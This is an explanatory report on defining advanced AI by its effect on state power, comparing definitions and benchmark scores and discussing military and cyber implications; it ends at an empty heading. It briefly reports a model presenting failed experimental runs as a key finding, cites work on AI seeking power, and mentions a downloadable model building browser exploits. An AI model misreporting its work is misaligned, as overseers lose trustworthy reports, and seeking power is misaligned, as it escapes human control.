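# Defining advanced AI by its effect on state power, and why capability thresholds are hard to fix

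## What does it mean to define advanced AI by state power?

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable artificial intelligence systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next. People who write laws about these systems or negotiate over them need a more precise definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms. Many of these definitions describe a system's form or the research path that leads to it, while others are based on its effects on the world.

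One such definition counts as advanced AI those frontier systems, from ones approaching human-level generality upward, that are powerful enough to substantially reshape states' military, economic and political power. It comes from work published in 2026 on how governments could restrain one another's AI projects, partly by agreement and partly by threatening to interfere with them. That purpose helps explain the focus on state power. Someone designing such an arrangement wants to know when one country's AI project becomes another country's security problem, which they can't learn from a score on a mathematics test.

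### Which systems count

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable models in late 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans, though definitions differ in detail. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The report, which urges the president of the European Commission to order a study of Europe's preparedness, says such systems could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Superintelligence, in its technical sense, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By September 2026, however, President Donald Trump had relabelled AI in general "super intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton,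 2026) compares his usage with the phrase's original meaning.

The state-power definition covers this whole range, with no upper limit. Its lower limit is vague because "approaching" AGI doesn't specify how close. Still, there is a reason to start below AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND mainly on the United States and China, asks whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the competitive race itself. If the ambiguous period is the dangerous one, a definition that applied only once AGI arrived would apply too late.

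Another argument for starting early is that a system may not need to be general to do damage. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, what matters for law and public safety is the overall effect on society or the appearance of particular dangerous capabilities, even in systems that are not fully general. But this argument supports covering more systems than the definition does. A specialised program that tracked submarines so well that a rival could no longer hide its nuclear missiles would shift military power a great deal. Read literally, the definition would exclude it, because nobody would describe it as approaching AGI. One could defend that result on the ground that a single-purpose military tool belongs in ordinary arms control, but the program would still meet the power test and be excluded only by the range of systems the definition covers.

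The word "frontier" causes a similar difficulty because it is relative. A model that leads the field this year will trail it in two or three years without becoming any less capable. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that laws that apply only to the most capable existing models leave a regulatory gap around older models that can still do serious harm. A small country might get its first real military benefit from AI by using a model that the leading laboratories retired long ago. The sensible fix is to treat a model as frontier if it was frontier at release, though the definition leaves this open.

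### How much change, and in whose power

"Powerful enough" refers to what a system could do, so a model can meet the definition even if nobody is using it. But its actual effect depends on who runs it, on how many chips, for what purpose, and how prepared their opponents are. Judging a model powerful enough therefore requires assumptions about the user and the scale of use, and the definition specifies neither.

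The definition also leaves open how large a change must be to count as substantial. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, clearly counts, but smaller changes are harder to judge. Suppose a system adds half a percentage point a year to one country's economic growth and nothing to its rival's. After twenty years, that country's economy would be about a tenth larger than it would otherwise have been. An economic historian might well call this a substantial change in the balance between the two, but a general planning for next spring would not.

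A definition based on state power has to specify what that power is compared with. If two rivals adopt the same system and each doubles its output and military strength, both become much stronger in absolute terms, but neither gains on the other. Both governments may also become much stronger relative to their own citizens. This report uses "strategic impact" to mean the change a system makes to what a state can do, relative to other states and to its own citizens. The doubling therefore counts if it changes the position of citizens, even though the balance between the two states does not change.

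Strategic impact can also be a loss of power. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops. Another question in the papers from Perry World House and RAND is whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give many more people access to destructive capabilities. In the second case, states in general might lose power to small groups, without any state gaining. That would still change state power, but a test based only on gains would miss it.

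Military power is the ability to use force or credibly threaten it. Economic power includes output and control over things that other countries need. Political power is the least clear of the three, since it could mean influence over foreign governments or a government's hold on its own population, and AI might affect these in quite different ways. The definition joins the three with "and", so strictly a system would have to shift all of them to qualify, which can hardly be the intention. "Or" is the better reading, because negotiators would worry about a model that let one side switch off the other's air defences even if it changed nobody's national income.

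Two governments could also accept the whole definition and still disagree about whether a particular model meets it, and there is no judge or procedure to settle the dispute.

Defining advanced AI by its effect on state power also builds a prediction into the term. The Centre for Future Generations defines AGI by ability and separately claims that AGI could reshape the global distribution of power. A reader can accept that definition and dispute the claim, and evidence could in principle settle the dispute. Under the state-power definition, "advanced AI will change the power of states" is true by definition. It remains an open question whether any real system will qualify, and if so, which one and when. This is a reasonable way to set up an analysis, as long as nobody later presents the built-in prediction as a finding.

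### Why a treaty designer would start here

The main attraction of defining advanced AI by state power is that states bargain, and sometimes fight, over power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that if either the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear economic, technological and military subjugation. Great powers facing threats of that kind have sometimes started preventive wars. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reconstructs an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who forecast that countries will attack a rival's AI data centres, with cyberweapons or even missiles, to stop it from building superintelligence alone. Delaney's reconstruction describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds humans in all *strategically important* domains, which is already close to a definition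 by power.

One can doubt that forecast and still accept the point about scope. The expected shift in power would provoke the attack, so an agreement that aims to prevent the attack has to cover whatever is expected to cause that shift. A definition in terms of power does so directly. Advisers to governments already frame their goals in terms of power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND that aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, and humanity's survival "with agency", through the transition to superintelligence.

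In that paper, RAND advises spending money now to keep options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The same uncertainty favours a test that does not depend on how developers build a system, since definitions tied to a technical route assume which route will work. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that if very powerful AI depends on a new scientific idea, a small team without a large computing budget could suddenly build it, and a rule about large computing budgets would not apply to that team. The power test would treat the team's system the same as one from the biggest data centre in the world, provided it had the same effects.

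For working out what an agreement needs to cover, the power test is a better starting point than a more technical measure, because the parties would at least be arguing about what they care about. A serious objection is that states disagree about power at least as much as they disagree about AI. A government that fears a rival's system has reason to exaggerate its importance, and the government that owns the system has reason to play it down. But a more technical measure would also be open to political dispute. Murdick and others, whose work the same review cites, found that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics analysts use to compare countries, and so which country appears to be ahead.

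### From analysis to a legal duty

An analytic definition identifies a problem so that people can study it, and can help them work out what an agreement should cover. Telling a company or a ministry what it must do on a given day requires a regulatory definition, which sets out who has a duty and when that duty begins. Those legally bound by the definition must therefore be able to check in advance whether it applies to them.

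According to the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, a regulatory definition should, among other things, be precise, understandable and practicable, and neither over-inclusive (catching cases it should not) nor under-inclusive (missing cases it should catch). *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* adds a suggestion from other work, "ex ante clarity", which means that one should be able to tell whether a given model falls under the rule before its release, and ideally before anyone builds it. Definitions by impact do badly on this. The review warns that people may only be able to judge a model's impact after the model has had time to spread through the economy. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay proposing a shared international AI programme, makes the same point about military competition, arguing that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive.

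Suppose a law requires every company to notify a regulator before it trains a system that will substantially reshape the power of states. A company trains a model to find flaws in software. Three years later, historians agree that the model shifted the balance of power between two countries, because one country's intelligence service adopted it quickly and the other was slow to repair its networks. The analysts who classed it as advanced AI were right, but when training began none of this had happened, and most of it depended on decisions inside two governments that the company could not see. An honest company could comply only by notifying the regulator of every system it trained, while a less honest one could report nothing and plausibly say that it had no way of knowing.

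Rule-makers get around this by using a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about, and by setting a threshold, the level at which a duty, limit or ban begins. For example, in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, before any later training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Here the limit is the threshold and the loss is the proxy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on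 the second stage of training, which teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems and write code, abilities that a state would presumably care about.

Another common proxy is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, such as the questions on the American bar exam. Benchmarks produce a number that two parties can compare, but passing an exam written for humans may be weak evidence of what a model can do elsewhere.

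A proxy can also stop serving its purpose after the law is in place, a problem that *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls "governance misspecification". In the late 1960s, the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing such weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit, so the ban did not cover it even though the wording was clear.

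Something similar may be happening to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an attractive proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones could have used more. Both writers were comparing the proxy with the danger it stands for. A legislature still needs the analytic definition to make that comparison after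 it has written a number into law.

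## How do other definitions and benchmark scores compare?

The state-power definition is one of dozens of definitions of advanced AI. Most of the well-known ones are based on what a system can do, how the world changes once people use it, or whether its abilities would give somebody power. Maas, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, puts the most dangerous capabilities in a separate group and also distinguishes the purposes a definition can serve. Engineers need one to know what to build, social scientists to study the results, and regulators to specify what a law covers. At least some of the disagreement over "AGI" arises because people need the term for different purposes.

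### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes it alongside several competing definitions. OpenAI's definition concerns capability rather than effect, even though it mentions economic value, because a system could meet it while sitting unused in a laboratory. Current models seem well short of that threshold. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the best success rate rose quickly from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026).

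"Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, defines five levels instead of a single threshold. An Emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across non-physical tasks, and a Competent one at least matches the median skilled adult at most of them. The higher levels are Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman, and a Superhuman AGI is better than every skilled human. The chatbots of 2023 were at the Emerging level. By November 2026 Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thought Anthropic's newest model was "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition excluded physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

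*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, comes closest to a numerical definition. It requires AGI to be at least as versatile and skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, from psychology, and splits intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but, like GPT-4, got zero for storing new long-term memories.

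Giving ten abilities equal weight is an odd choice for questions about state power. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 in mathematics and six in processing sound, but a defence ministry would hardly value those gains equally. The total also depends on how the scores are combined. If they were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's total would be zero because it has a memory score of zero.

The most abstract definition in this group has the same gap. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a system's Legg-Hutter score, which is its expected performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose. In the standard version, each task has a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple tasks count most. The formula does not account for what a task is worth to anyone. The paper calls societal progress very important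 but leaves it out, on the grounds that working out how to measure it is far beyond the paper's scope.

### Definitions by effect

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" instead in 2016, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't compare AI with human minds, so a collection of narrow systems could meet it. It also requires actual effects on the world, which excludes even a brilliant machine if nobody uses it.

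Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later complained that people were using the term for changes of very different sizes. They reserved "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. "Transformative" AI could make practically irreversible changes to most important aspects of life and society, and "narrowly transformative" AI could do so within one area. This distinction is useful for thinking about states because a system might transform naval warfare without changing farming.

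Other definitions set a numerical threshold for AI's economic effect. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has suggested growth of 10% a year as the sign of true AGI, and METR also lists a test of $100 billion in profits. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, so no current AI passes the growth test. Growth is also a poor measure of state power. An AI that let one country shut down its rivals' electricity grids would greatly shift the balance of power between them, but world output would fall.

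### Definitions by power

The oldest definition of AGI in METR's briefing covers military use. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise need human intelligence. Companies and computer scientists later defined the term mostly in terms of cognitive ability and jobs.

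In a long report on whether AI might seek power for itself, Joe Carlsmith returned to something closer to Gubrud's concern. He defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He adds two conditions, that the system makes and carries out plans and that it understands how gaining power over people and its surroundings would affect those plans. These conditions make sense for someone worried about AI taking power from humans, but much less sense for a navy worried about its submarines being detected, because a submarine tracker would meet neither.

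Delaney's reconstruction of the argument about attacks on data centres sets a higher threshold, exceeding humans in *all* strategically important domains. Proposals to speak of "strategically superhuman" agents also emphasise strategic abilities. Hendrycks is a lead author of both the data-centre argument and the contrasting ten-part psychological test, though he presumably had different questions in mind for each.

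Carlsmith's condition is a hybrid, based on ability at tasks chosen for their connection to power. Testers can measure that ability in advance.

| Definition | Wording, shortened | What it would count today |
|---|---|---|
| **By ability** | | |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Highly autonomous; outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably nothing |
| "Levels of AGI", Google DeepMind (2023) | Five levels, from unskilled human to better than all skilled humans | 2023 chatbots are Emerging; Mollick's verdict would put Fable 5.2 near or above Competent |
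| *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and others | Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Not GPT-5, at 57 out of 100 |
| **By effect** | | |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky (2016) | Brings about a transition at least like the agricultural or industrial revolution | Nothing so far, though a transition could have begun |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Three sizes of practically irreversible change | Perhaps "narrowly transformative" AI, in software |
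| Growth test, Nadella | 10% economic growth a year | Nothing |
| **By power** | | |
| Gubrud (1997) | Usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence | Probably nothing |
| Advanced capability, Carlsmith | Beats the best humans at some tasks that grant significant power | Arguable, and it depends on how many tasks "some" means |
| Delaney's reconstruction | Exceeds humans in all strategically important domains | Nothing |
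| State-power definition (2026) | Frontier systems and beyond that could substantially reshape states' power | Arguable, and it depends on the user and the scale of use |

### Does "power" escape the argument about "AGI"?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the disagreements in this table won't be settled by better evidence as the field matures. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested". Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts, however much evidence they share, because they use the word both to describe a thing and to judge it.

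As Aguilera Briones puts it, three influential accounts of intelligence seem to describe three quantities rather than give three estimates of one. Google DeepMind's ladder measures performance and breadth. The test by Hendrycks and his co-authors measures a profile of human mental abilities. François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best entry in a 2025 competition built on his approach solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

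To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones assessed one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only a performance-based definition could support the claim. The ladder, the psychological test and Chollet's approach did not support it, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so this is more a demonstration than a test. It also leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular that the disputants share an exemplar. They arguably share one, the human mind, but disagree about which of its features matter.

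The prediction looks right to a point. The definitions agree at the extremes. A pocket calculator fails every ability test, and a machine better than every human at everything would pass them all. The definitions disagree about systems in between, which is where models are now and where any law in the next few years would have to draw its line. Some people also have a stake in which definition is chosen. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever fixes the definition also fixes when someone can announce "we have arrived", an announcement that moves company valuations and may trigger regulation.

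Defining advanced AI by its effect on power doesn't remove all of these problems. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that power is an essentially contested concept. On a narrow view, a government has power when it wins open disputes. On wider views, it also has power when it keeps disputes from arising or shapes what people want. If millions of people abroad take daily advice from one country's chatbot, then on the widest view that country gradually gains power as the advice shapes what they want, but on the narrow view it gains none until it wins a dispute it would otherwise have lost.

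How governments talk about AI also matters. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) divides AGI by purpose into "low" systems for commerce and "high" ones for defence, intelligence and state survival. Max adapts this division from Casier, who studied relations between the European Union and Russia and found that the line between vital and routine matters is a "subjective categorization in political discourse itself". The two sides kept trading energy while their security relations collapsed. If a pipeline can count as routine business or a national vulnerability depending on who describes it, so can an AI model. Max adds that material conditions limit these framings, and that European firms with good experience of Chinese hardware may not accept an American description of it as a threat.

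So defining advanced AI by its effect on state power moves part of the dispute to the word "power". This still seems an improvement, because many of the smaller questions it raises are factual, such as whether a given model can break into a given kind of network, and two hostile governments could in principle get the same answer. A company also has less to gain from announcing that its product upsets the balance between nuclear powers than from announcing that it has built AGI. But evidence won't settle how to weigh a military loss against an economic gain, or a state's strength abroad against its control over its own citizens.

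### How testers make a score

A benchmark avoids these arguments by fixing the tasks first. Researchers collect problems with a clear way to mark them, run a model on each and report the share it gets right. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because once the best models all score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is better.

The research group Epoch AI gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which says how sharply scores rise as models improve. Statistical software fits all these numbers together, so that an S-shaped curve matches the real scores as well as possible:

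expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. A benchmark's difficulty follows from how overlapping sets of models did on it, and nobody sets it by hand. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record, 169.

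When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is easier to picture because it is measured in minutes and hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes human experts. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a similar S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer for humans, and reads the horizon from the curve.

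In March 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes. By the following winter Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes. METR (2026) warns that this figure describes how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it half the time, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a human would.

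### Where scores and strategic weight come apart

The general index hides differences that a government would care about. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software (164 to 167). Epoch also produces a separate cybersecurity index, and many of its tests are not in the general one. A treaty that used the general index would therefore leave out many of the tests most obviously relevant to the military. Highly specialised models, such as the submarine tracker discussed earlier, can also score low on the general index while being very good at their speciality.

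Scores also change over time. Lee's figure for Astra was 166, and the November newsletter gave 169. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed. Epoch has also revised its statistical method. These changes hardly matter for research, but a law with a threshold of 168 would have covered Astra under the second figure and not the first.

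METR's measure has reached the limit of what it can reliably measure. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. In May, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from about one working day to more than a working week. In March, METR had also estimated that correcting for uncertainty about how long tasks take people might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

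Longer tasks would raise the benchmark's ceiling, but they are expensive. A reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says the existing human timings took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. Its writer expects the cost to grow exponentially as tasks get longer and the results to become less meaningful, partly because few jobs of 16 hours or more are self-contained.

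Horizons also vary hugely by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a computer screen than on software tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within software, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance job didn't correlate with whether a model could do it. If a task's difficulty for models doesn't track its price, there's little reason to expect it to track military value.

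Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named after. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark may mostly measure familiarity with a certain kind of exam question. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored them. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

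Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work from their own organisation. The two best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would still have rejected their work or returned it for revision on every task. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these newer models met the standard, although they top Epoch's own index.

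Scores can also understate a model's importance, since a model that is useless as an employee can still matter a great deal to a state. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied published security fixes and worked out how to exploit the flaws before the fixes reached users. The experiment ran offline, and the method failed on Chrome. But Firefox has over 200 million users, and an intelligence service needs such a method to work only some of the time, which is hard to predict from a general score.

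### The case for scores

Benchmark scores can be available before a model is released, unlike the evidence of its effects that a definition by effect requires. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a regulator who wanted a score before release would have to allow at least that long.

Scores can also be reproduced. METR publishes its analysis code, and a rival's experts could rerun a test on the same model to see whether they get a similar score. A result that your own side has reproduced is harder to dispute than a historian's judgement about which technology decided a conflict. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google proposal for testing AI against a list of human mental abilities, argues that policymakers find it hard to design effective rules without empirical grounding. A definition based on power would leave them with the same difficulty if it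 never led to a test.

Repeating a test has limits. Developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks, and METR keeps its tasks private partly to keep the test valid, which makes them harder for a suspicious foreign government to check. Rerunning the same few long tasks also does little to narrow a wide interval. But testers can work on these problems.

Choosing the tasks differently would help most. Carlsmith's hybrid suggests starting from the activities that give states power and building tests for those. Two governments would learn more about their relative position from a result on finding submarines or breaking into hardened networks than from any average that includes hearing and essay-writing. They would still disagree about which activities to test, and to settle that they need an account of how a machine's ability becomes power for a state.

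## How could AI change military, economic and political power?

AI could make a state more powerful by improving its weapons, enlarging its economy or increasing its influence over what people believe and do. The evidence for these effects is uneven. Researchers have measured AI persuasion fairly well. Official statistics cover the economy in detail but don't isolate AI's part in it. Most claims about AI and nuclear weapons are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

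### Faster weapons science

A state gains a military lead when its scientists discover something that rivals can't yet match, and the pace of discovery has always depended on how many trained people the state could pay. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, argues that AI could loosen this limit. If AI systems can propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse results, research capacity grows with the supply of computers. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, which is comparable to the Pentagon's 2025 budget of about $140 billion for research, development and testing.

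The main example is the missile submarine. The United States, Britain, France and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy can't destroy a submarine it can't find. This gives each country a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack.

Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. A century's worth of progress would then take a decade, so by 2040 navies would have the sensors that planners had expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve missile submarines of the new Columbia class, and the last of them would enter service designed to hide from sensors that were already long obsolete. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before this submarine first deploys, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life, which implies retirement in about 2080.

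The arithmetic is correct, but the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. The physics of magnetic detection gives some idea of what the speed-up would have to achieve. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a good enough magnetometer can detect this. But the distortion weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be about a thousand times as sensitive to find the same hull from ten times as far away. Background noise also drowns out faint signals. AI can help by learning to separate the signal from the noise and by combining magnetic readings with other kinds. Superconducting magnetometers are extremely sensitive, but they must be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI might also help chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough here.

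Sensor range matters because oceans are so big. To cover 10 million square kilometres with sensors that each have a range of one kilometre, a navy would need more than 3 million. If each had a range of ten kilometres, it would need about 32,000. AI might design the longer-range sensor quickly, but somebody would still have to build tens of thousands, put them in the sea and keep them powered and connected. That work seems unlikely to go ten times as fast.

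Many AI researchers nevertheless expect a general speed-up of this size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These were opinions about a hypothetical system, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of oceanography or naval procurement. Pruet and colleagues admit that AI's effect on science has been measured very little so far and that there is no sound way to project it.

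### Cyber operations

The evidence is better for cyber operations, which don't depend on building new hardware. An attacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, work through the network to the machines that matter, and stay hidden until it is time to attack. This takes skilled people, who are scarce in most countries, but models now do much of it cheaply. The attacks on Firefox described earlier cost about $1,000 each, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest practice network unaided. However, that network had no active defenders, and an important military network would have them.

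AI-assisted hacking wouldn't necessarily make war more likely. In a chapter of the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon suggests that it could make commanders on both sides less sure that their own equipment will work. A general who can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault has a reason to avoid complicated operations. Fearon makes an exception for a state that can clear its rival's intrusions out of its own systems while disabling the rival's communications, which could gain a great deal, at least for a while.

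### Decisive strategic advantage

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the lead over all rivals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument that the first to build superintelligence would gain such a lead. The leader would use AI to do the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Its systems would improve fastest because they were already the best, so its lead would keep growing. It would then use them to develop weapons until it could easily disarm every rival, and use that position to stop anyone else from catching up.

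How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If the leader's systems doubled in ability every month, a three-month lead would make them eight times as capable as the runner-up's. If they doubled every two years, the same lead would make them only about 9% more capable. Amadori and colleagues contrast this "dominance doctrine" with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that beats all the others.

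Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that superintelligence could confer this kind of advantage because it would speed up all later military innovation. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would overturn deterrence as well, perhaps through a "transparent ocean" in which submarines couldn't hide, or an impenetrable missile defence. They liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire, but the comparison is of limited help because Cortés also had thousands of local allies and benefited from a smallpox epidemic.

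Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so relative size matters much less than it used to. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

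The submarines show how hard the first of these would be. Suppose a country keeps four at sea, and its rival has the same independent chance of finding and sinking each one. If that chance is 50%, at least one submarine survives 94% of the time. At 90%, at least one survives about a third of the time, and at 99%, only 4% of the time. So sensing could improve for years before it threatened the deterrent much, and the threat could then grow very quickly.

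But the defender would respond, and it has other weapons too. The countermeasures Fearon lists include decoys, bombers kept in the air, mobile launchers and bombs hidden in advance inside the attacker's country. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Russia into Lake Baikal and China into Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. A missile shield would also struggle to stop warheads that changed course unpredictably, and it couldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Because the attacker couldn't rehearse, thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and its leader would have to rely on a simulation when the survival of the country's cities was at stake.

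A cyberattack is more worrying because one flaw in the command system could cut off communication with every submarine at once. Fearon's answer is to keep such systems physically disconnected from other networks and to rely partly on printed codes. He adds that communications would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but the country might then have several bigger problems than its nuclear weapons.

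Fearon's argument looks right for a large nuclear power that has time to respond. In the OpenAI example it would not have that time, because submarines take decades to design and build, though hiding places and decoys take much less. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so his argument also offers little reassurance to the rest. Even between nuclear powers, he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His objection leaves the possibility of "subnuclear dominance" largely intact, and that would easily count as a substantial change in military power.

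Even if Fearon is right, Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fear of a first strike might still make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

### Economic power

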